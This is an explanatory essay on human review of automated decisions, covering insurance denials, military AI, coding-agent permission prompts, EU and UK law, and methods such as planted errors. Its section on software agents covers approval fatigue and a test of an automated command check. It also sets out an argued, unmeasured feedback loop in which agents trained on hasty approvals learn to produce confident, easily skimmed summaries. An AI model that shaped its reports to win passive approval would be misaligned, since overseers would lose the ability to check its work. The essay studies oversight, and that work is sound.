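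Cigna told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides summarise their case, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says that medical directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a denial. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admits using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary.

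The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. A doctor who reads one coverage policy and then signs 50 claims with the same mismatch could average a second or two per claim. But that doctor has checked only a rule, and the reasons for an exception are usually in the patient's file. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no earlier record of a deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer who read his medical record found the test justified.

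Appeals correct few such mistakes if few patients appeal. Cigna estimated that 5 per cent of patients would appeal a PXDX denial, which would leave 285,000 of 300,000 denials unchallenged. In a later article, ProPublica reported that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals to approve a procedure in advance, and that about 80 per cent of the appealed refusals were overturned. The 80 per cent figure does not measure how often PXDX is wrong, because it concerns another process and people probably appeal when they have a strong case.

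Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their claim for denied benefits at the end of March 2025. He let some of them pursue claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in plan members' interests. According to Courthouse News, he did so because Cigna's own rules required a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. The two sides were still questioning witnesses in August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) filed that month, which cites an earlier order setting the trial for 30 November 2027. The 1.2-second figure comes from leaked documents, is disputed by Cigna and has not been tested at trial.

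UnitedHealth, like Cigna, is in court. Potter (2026), a critic of the industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that a 2023 suit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict algorithm has survived a major challenge and forced the company to hand over internal information.

### Human involvement in military decisions

Time pressure can be greatest where a mistake is hardest to repair. An insurer can later pay a claim it wrongly denied, but nobody can undo a strike on the wrong building, and a target may move while an officer checks the evidence.

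In November 2026 the American and Chinese governments both endorsed a human role in such decisions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026). China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

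The first part of Bessent's statement covers any military decision, but the second covers only major actions, which might not include a single strike. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

Requiring that a human be "involved" also sets no minimum for time or evidence. Suppose a command post always has one officer on duty. If a system proposes 480 strikes a day, the officer has three minutes for each, but only 18 seconds if it proposes 4,800. A human is involved in every decision in both cases. A stronger rule would limit how many proposals one officer may handle, or specify what the officer must examine before approving a strike.

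### Software agents that ask permission

A software agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks in many steps, such as editing files and running commands. Many agents ask for permission before a risky step, so a user may face dozens or hundreds of requests a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, accepted 93 per cent of requests at that time. By August 2026 they accepted 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

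Most commands are safe, so this figure, like doctors' high dismissal rates for alerts, does not prove carelessness. An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence. 1,053 paid testers each worked on a coding task, during which the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. They also ran the same commands through "auto mode", an automated check that Anthropic was about to make the default in place of most permission requests.

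| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the automated check caught 89 per cent. If both had held a veto, they would have caught 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. Those six were about 5 per cent of the commands that the check missed.

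The share that testers caught also fell, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but those who reached 50 requests may also have clicked through faster from the start.

Anthropic has an interest in the result, since it was promoting the automated check. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, so developers at work may be more careful. Even if developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

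Developers seem to put more effort into larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that the agent proposed, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans may have been sound but not the design the user preferred, so the 39 per cent does not measure how often users caught errors.

Interviews help to explain how developers cope with the volume. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, spoke to 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom worked at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, partly because they gave it small tasks that finished quickly. Most of their checking came afterwards, when they often relied on four shortcuts:

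- They took the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They treated code that passed its tests as correct.
- They skimmed the output and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject themselves.

Each shortcut saves time but misses a particular kind of error. For example, an agent may depart from its plan, and a test finds only the faults its writer thought of. The last shortcut is the most worrying because it removes the check where the developer is least able to notice a mistake.

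Some developers were far stricter, and one read and approved every line when the code was part of a larger system. But reading takes longer when somebody else wrote the code, and one developer spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to change a font size. Asking the agent to fix a fault can also mean reviewing everything again, since the agent may have changed other parts. The interviews do not show how many errors got through. These developers were experienced and worked at well-resourced companies, and Dhanorkar and colleagues expect others to find the work harder.

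### Whether agent design weakens the reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that such problems have causes beyond heavy workloads. In their view, "oversight degrades the overseer", and the way companies build agents speeds this up.

They argue that the user wants to finish a task but is also supposed to judge whether each step is safe, using plans, logs and explanations that appear faster than anyone can read them. Since most steps need no correction, they say, the user starts approving passively, loses track of what the agent is doing and, over time, may lose the skill needed to judge its work.

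A feedback loop could make hasty approval more common. Developers often train language models on human ratings and evaluate agents by how often users approve their work. A tired user's quick approval then counts as a success. If confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim get more approvals, training will favour them, which will make careful review less likely.

The evidence for this argument is uneven. The falling catch rate in Anthropic's experiment fits the claim about fatigue, but the experiment covered a single session. The interviews fit the claim about passive approval, but they are not fully independent support because Passi co-wrote both papers. Evidence of lasting skill loss remains thin, as the colonoscopy research showed. Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop "potential", and nobody appears to have measured it in a deployed agent.

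They also answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine gives people something to read, while people using an agent must authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but note that explanations help only people who still have the attention to study them. The third is that better-trained agents will make human oversight unnecessary. They answer that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, and that training on users' approvals cannot produce it if the users have stopped checking.

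The case for supporting human attention is weakest where a machine can do the checking. In Anthropic's experiment, testers would still have done far worse than the automated check even if they had been much more attentive. The case is stronger where the right answer depends on what the user wants or knows, which an automated check may not be able to determine.

### What the alternatives give up

An institution that can't hire four more reviewers can still choose how to use the one it has. The table uses the same 400 cases, 20 of which have wrong recommendations.

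| Arrangement | Cases examined | Time for each | Wrong recommendations nobody examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 400 | 72 seconds | 0 |
| Review a random tenth | 40 | 12 minutes | 18 |
| Review the riskiest tenth, if it contains half the errors | 40 | 12 minutes | 10 |
| Accept only 80 cases | 80 | 6 minutes | 0, but 320 cases must go elsewhere |

Random sampling gives a reliable estimate of how often the system is wrong, but it loses most of the protection for individuals. After 20 working days, the reviewer would have examined 800 cases, enough to estimate an error rate of 5 per cent to within about 1.5 percentage points. The institution could then stop or repair a system that was getting worse, but most of the people already wronged would never hear about the error.

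Reviewing the riskiest cases catches more errors if the institution can identify those cases. Mitchell and colleagues suggest limiting what an agent may do without approval, so that people can focus on decisions that need judgement. Cases within the limits then get no human check, and a mistake in setting the limits affects all of them.

Fewer, larger approvals help when the parts are related. Grouping 400 cases into 40 batches gives the reviewer 12 minutes per batch, but that is still 72 seconds per case. A developer can benefit from seeing all the changes for one task together, because understanding one change helps with the next. Fifty patients who happened to have the same test have much less in common, so a doctor who signs their denials together learns little about any of them. Larger approvals also remove the chance to stop a step before it happens, so they are unsuitable for actions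 such as deleting a database.

An institution can delay irreversible steps, but this doesn't increase the number of cases a reviewer can examine each day. If 400 cases arrive each day and the reviewer can examine 80, the backlog grows by 320 a day, however long each case waits. Delay helps mainly when someone else can use the time, such as a patient who sends in a missing record before a denial takes effect. The loss of speed matters little to an insurer but may make a military system useless.

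Limiting automation to what people can properly review protects everyone whose case the system handles, but can remove the reason for having the system. Former Cigna executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PXDX list, it expected to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. Individual review would have cost more than it saved, so Cigna would probably have gone on paying for the test without looking at the files. Patients would have avoided those bills, but Cigna and its clients would have paid for some unnecessary tests.

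The institution could also let the machine decide and stop presenting the signature as a check. In Anthropic's experiment, removing the testers would have let through six more dangerous commands out of 1,053. But then no person would answer for the individual decision or contribute knowledge the machine lacks. Anthropic keeps some human review for this or a similar reason. Its agent goes back to asking permission after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

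Mitchell and colleagues suggest that institutions test what their current reviewers catch by planting known errors among the real cases, and give reviewers who miss them a break, another task or more training. Reviewing the planted cases takes time from real ones, and staff may reasonably object to the surveillance, especially if managers use the results to judge their performance.

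## What the law counts as human review, and how to test for it

A doctor who signs 50 insurance denials in ten seconds has formally decided all 50. Whether the law counts this as human review depends on the country. Most rules concern the reviewer's role and powers, and hardly any require evidence that the reviewer catches errors.

### A score that settles the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An automatic refusal of an online loan application is one example. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it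 must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

A company could try to get around the word "solely" by having an employee sign whatever the machine proposes. The EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), dealt with a related way around it in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A woman who had been refused a loan because of negative information from SCHUFA asked it what data it held. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but would not reveal the factors and their weights because they were trade secrets. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions.

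The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, applicants could be left without an explanation of the score. SCHUFA would not have to explain it, and the bank could not because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates it. The scoring is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies, and the CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law provided one.

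The ruling makes a token signature at the bank much less useful, but the court gave no figure for "strongly", so nobody knows whether a lender that follows 80 per cent of poor scores is covered. The court's reasoning also relied on there being three parties, so when a welfare office scores claimants itself and its own officer signs the result, a court would have to decide whether the officer's part in the decision was real.

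The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22. According to the digital-rights network EDRi (2026), the change would weaken the article's prohibition, which now has limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise draft among the member states dropped the idea. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. They still have to negotiate the GDPR changes with the European Parliament, and the existing article applies until they finish.

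### Oversight under the AI Act

The GDPR restricts decisions that no person takes part in, while Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets out what people overseeing "high-risk" systems must be able to do. These systems include those that score borrowers or assess claims for benefits. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits. According to the text published by the European Commission, they must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output and halt the system with a "stop" button or similar control.

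The article names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Awareness is a weak safeguard, because a person can know about the bias and still give in to it. The article also does not mention the opposite mistake, rejecting good advice.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that ordinary compliance tests do not suit a requirement for human oversight. An inspector can quickly check that a stop button exists and works, but needs an experiment to find out whether the person beside it would press it at the right moment. The paper also notes that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific duties.

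Article 14 is most specific about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. If a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned fans, staff may not act on the match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. Each of them in effect holds a veto, so the rule should reduce wrongful ejections but let in a few more banned fans. It will achieve less if the second person sees the first one's answer and copies it. The text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya also exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person check where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, and a false match can do the most harm in these settings.

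None of this applies yet. Lawmakers originally set a start date of August 2026 for most high-risk uses but have since postponed it. Under the amended timetable on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law site, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although public authorities must make their systems comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that starts using a scoring system in early 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design may therefore never have to comply.

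### "Meaningful" involvement in Britain and California

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but Articles 22A to 22D have since replaced Article 22 in the British version, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. Under the new rules, in force since February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to predict things such as a person's behaviour or finances. Ministers can make regulations that settle that question for particular kinds of case.

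British organisations may now make most significant decisions by machine alone, provided they tell people and let them comment, ask for a human and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. These safeguards do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved, so an organisation has a reason to call its human review meaningful. A claimant whose case got only a token review may then have no right to demand a proper one.

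California's privacy regulator has written a more detailed test. From 1 January 2027, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing or loans must follow its rules on that technology unless a person involved in the decision knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Someone who signs 50 refusals in ten seconds may have the knowledge and the authority, but can hardly have done the analysis.

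| Rule | What decides whether the human role is enough | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The decision does not rest solely on automated processing | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers can understand, override and stop the system | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| UK, Article 22A | Human involvement is "meaningful" | February 2026 |
| California | A person understands and analyses the output and can change the decision | January 2027 |

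A reviewer could meet the criteria in every row and still not make decisions more accurate, just as the radiologists' average accuracy did not significantly improve when they saw an AI's estimates.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, sets a higher standard. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) calls oversight "meaningful" only if it improves the quality of the system's decisions, and "effective" only if it has a tangible good effect, such as preventing harm. By that definition, a conscientious reviewer who makes more decisions worse than better does not provide meaningful oversight. The guidance is not an interpretation of the law, so an institution could fail this standard without breaking any rule.

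The guidance also includes four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer needs a way to intervene, the relevant information, real freedom to override, and "fitting intentions", meaning a commitment to reducing the risks to the people affected. None of the four laws in the table includes the last condition, but an experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre suggests that it matters. About 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions, some with advice from an AI designed to reduce bias and others with advice from one that was not. The EDPS reports that they were no more likely to follow fair advice than unfair advice, and that they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

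### Whether a duty to review makes things better

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes flawed tools acceptable without fixing them. For example, an agency that would never let a tool with a 20 per cent error rate stop benefits by itself may buy it if an officer signs each decision.

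Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid benefits, illustrates the second objection. It compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their tax records, often by spreading a year's income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and claimed benefits while out of work in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and so to have claimed dishonestly. Staff were formally responsible for checking the debts, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded them for issuing more notices. More diligent staff could have protected individual claimants, but the method itself was faulty and needed to be abandoned.

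Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all for that decision and show evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. The EDPS describes a related scheme by the legal scholar Johann Laux, in which organisations justify each system in a detailed report, rotate their overseers and publish the results of tests of how well the oversight works.

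The experiments and field studies described so far suggest that Green's first objection generally holds, with exceptions. Some judges improved on their bail tool, and German radiologists found cancers after an alert made them look again. These exceptions are a good argument for his remedy, because nobody could have known in advance which arrangements would work. But the remedy could do harm if agencies applied it only to new tools. Caseworkers deciding alone also make mistakes, usually without any evidence that their method works, and an agency that had to meet a high standard before changing anything might keep a worse process for years. A fairer rule would require agencies to compare the proposed arrangement with the current one.

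Another reply is that human review has purposes besides accuracy. *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, connects the article with human dignity and describes it as protecting people from becoming the mere object of a machine's decision. On this view, a tenant facing eviction is entitled to have a person hear their explanation and take responsibility for the answer, even if that person is no more accurate than the machine. A human decision-maker can also be questioned on appeal.

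This is a serious reason to keep people involved, but it doesn't justify review by people who barely look at the file, because a signature given in one second does nothing for anyone's dignity. Review can also lower accuracy. In the earlier break-even example, reviewing a 90 per cent accurate machine added 40 wrong decisions per 1,000 cases, and the people affected might well have accepted less dignity to avoid those errors.

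Holding hearings only on request partly solves the problem of limited review time, and the GDPR's right to human intervention already provides some basis for it. If 50 people in 1,000 ask for a hearing, an official can spend 20 times as long on each of them as when reviewing everybody. But people who do not know that a machine was involved, or who cannot write a convincing letter, are the least likely to ask, so an institution that relies on requests still needs to check a sample of the cases in which nobody asked.

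### When the reviewer takes the blame

Responsibility can also fall on a person who had little power over the outcome. Elish, who helped coin "liability sponge", also calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator" (Elish, quoted by the EDPS).

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. American accident investigators found that she was too distracted to react in time and that Uber had not done enough to make sure its drivers paid attention. Prosecutors charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment, but not the company.

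She was partly at fault, which makes the case harder than Elish's phrase might suggest. Still, Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly, spending hours watching a machine that seldom fails. The EDPS recommends that investigators ask why the system let so many alerts pile up before they ask why the operator missed one. Likewise, if a caseworker with 72 seconds per file approves a wrong recommendation, the manager who set the workload is more to blame than the caseworker.

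### What a 2 per cent override rate can mean

The figure that institutions most often have to hand is the override rate, because the software records it automatically. It mixes together the machine's accuracy (a), the catch rate (C) and the false override rate (F):

override rate = (1 − a)C + aF

Many combinations give the same answer. Each of the reviewers in this table overrides 20 recommendations in 1,000, or 2 per cent.

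| Reviewer and machine | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones overridden | Right ones overridden | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer, 98% accurate machine | 20 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| Inattentive reviewer, 80% accurate machine | 200 | 16 | 4 | 8% |
| Random clicking, 95% accurate machine | 50 | 1 | 19 | 2% |

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess a domestic violence victim's risk of further attacks. An external audit, cited by the EDPS, found that officers followed its assessment in 95 per cent of cases. The EDPS comments that such close agreement may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about how independent the officers' judgement is, and the figure fits both readings equally well.

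An override rate is informative when the machine's error rate is also known. The catch rate, meaning the share of the machine's errors that reviewers correct, cannot be higher than the override rate divided by the error rate. If VioGén misjudged 10 per cent of cases, officers who overrode it in 5 per cent could have corrected at most half of its errors. If it misjudged 25 per cent, they could have corrected at most a fifth. VioGén's error rate is hard to establish because police protection may prevent the attack that would have shown an assessment to be right.

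Sometimes a low override rate mainly reflects how the office is managed. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used a system that sorted jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to change a person's category. But according to the EDPS, they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above. Under these conditions, the override rate doesn't show whether advisers agreed with the system or whether the system was any good.

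A high override rate is no more reassuring than a low one, since the mid-Atlantic judges who did better than their tool overrode it about as often as those who did worse. If a regulator set a minimum override rate, reviewers would only learn to reject a few recommendations each week to meet it.

### Planting errors

Airport security uses a more direct method. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags at unpredictable times, then immediately shows screeners whether they spotted the weapon. The airport knows how many fakes it inserted, so it can calculate what share each screener found. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands used the same principle.

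An office that reviews recommendations could do it as follows:

1. Collect closed cases in which the right decision is known with reasonable certainty.
2. Give some of them a wrong recommendation and others a right one.
3. Mix both among the live cases, so that reviewers cannot tell them apart.
4. Record what the reviewer decides, and withdraw each test case before anyone acts on it.

Right recommendations have to be included because a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

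Suppose a reviewer catches 12 of 40 planted errors. The catch rate is 30 per cent, but luck affects a test of this size. A standard way to allow for it is the Wilson interval. If p is the share caught, n the number planted and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²]) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

If reviewers catch 12 of 40 planted errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their catch rate runs from roughly 18 to 45 per cent. Although that range is wide, it would make it hard for the office to sustain a claim that its reviewers catch half of all errors, because a reviewer who did so would catch 12 or fewer out of 40 less than once in 100 such tests. To narrow the interval to about five percentage points either side of 30 per cent, the office would need to plant around 320 errors. It could spread these over ten reviewers to learn how the office performs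 as a whole, but it would then know little about any one reviewer.

Whether the reviewer helps also depends on the false override rate. Suppose the same reviewer overrides 4 of 80 planted right recommendations, or 5 per cent, with an interval from about 2 to 12 per cent. The catch rate is then six times the false override rate, which by the break-even rule is enough for a machine that is up to about 86 per cent accurate. But the true ratio could be much lower or higher. Combining the least favourable ends of the two intervals gives 1.5, and combining the most favourable ends gives 23. Although both extremes are unlikely, 120 test cases are too few to show whether this reviewer improves on a 90 per cent accurate machine, which requires a ratio above nine.

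Planted errors can also make reviewers seem better at catching mistakes than they are, because people find common targets more easily than rare ones. If the machine is wrong in 1 per cent of cases and the office adds 40 errors to 400 live files, errors become ten times as common as usual. Spreading the same 40 errors over 4,000 files would only double their frequency. Planted errors can also be too easy to spot. Changing a right recommendation to a wrong one on an easy case creates a mistake that any attentive person would notice, but the cases that real machines get wrong are often hard for people as well.

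Real past errors are therefore better test material than invented ones. But most of the errors an office knows about were caught by a reviewer or on appeal, so they too may be easier to catch than average. The best source is a random sample of old cases that experts have re-examined from scratch. An office worried about discrimination could also plant the same error in files that differ only in the claimant's apparent ethnic background, and compare how often reviewers correct it.

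### Blind second decisions

Planting errors requires cases with known answers. Where these are scarce, a second person can judge a sample of live cases without seeing the machine's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. The EDPS discusses this as the parallel form of the "four-eyes principle". In the sequential form, the second person sees the first decision and confirms or challenges it, which takes less work but reintroduces the risk of anchoring.

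Suppose an office runs this test on 200 cases. The blind reviewers, who don't see the machine's recommendation, disagree with it in 60 cases. The ordinary reviewers, who do see it, override it in only four, all of which are among those 60. Seeing the recommendation evidently has a large effect on what people decide. But the ordinary reviewers aren't necessarily negligent, because the machine may have been right in most of the disputed cases.

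The office can find out by giving the 60 disputed cases to a panel of experts. If the panel sides with the machine in 45 of them, following the machine was usually right. In the other 15, the machine was wrong and the blind reviewers noticed. If three of the four overrides were among those 15, the ordinary reviewers caught a fifth of the errors that the blind reviewers noticed. Their true catch rate may be lower, because this method does not count errors that the blind reviewers shared with the machine.

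### Withholding the advice at random

Neither method measures how much the recommendation itself changes decisions. The office can measure this by withholding the recommendation in a random share of cases, as researchers did with the bail tool in Wisconsin.

This would also make "draws strongly" more precise. Suppose a bank refuses 96 per cent of applicants with poor scores. That figure alone does not show dependence on the score, because loan officers who never saw it might have refused the same people for low income or missed payments. If officers refuse 94 per cent of comparable applicants when the score is hidden, the score has little effect. If they refuse 60 per cent, it accounts for more than a third of the refusals. The German court's finding in the SCHUFA case concerned how often refusal followed a poor score, so a bank with a favourable experiment could not be certain of escaping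 Article 22. The experiment would still be better evidence than a statement that its staff use their judgement.

Hiding the advice can be wrong if people's safety depends on it. A hospital would not hide alerts about dangerous drug combinations to see how doctors manage without them. It could delay the alert until the doctor has recorded a prescription, which shows what the doctor would have done without it and still protects the patient.

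### Timing the review

Review time is the easiest evidence to get, since the software usually logs it. It is useful for ruling out that a review took place. If a proper check requires reading a ten-page medical report, a reviewer who closed the case after four seconds, or never opened the report, could not have found an error in it. How long a check should take depends on the task. The EDPS points out that confirming that a photograph shows somebody driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is breaking the law.

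A long review proves much less. Dell'Acqua's recruiters took longer with the weaker AI without clearly making better decisions, and reviewers who know they are being timed can leave a file open without reading it. An auditor could instead look at how review time varies between files. Reviewers who spend 40 seconds on every file, including those with planted errors or contradictory documents, are probably not responding to the contents.
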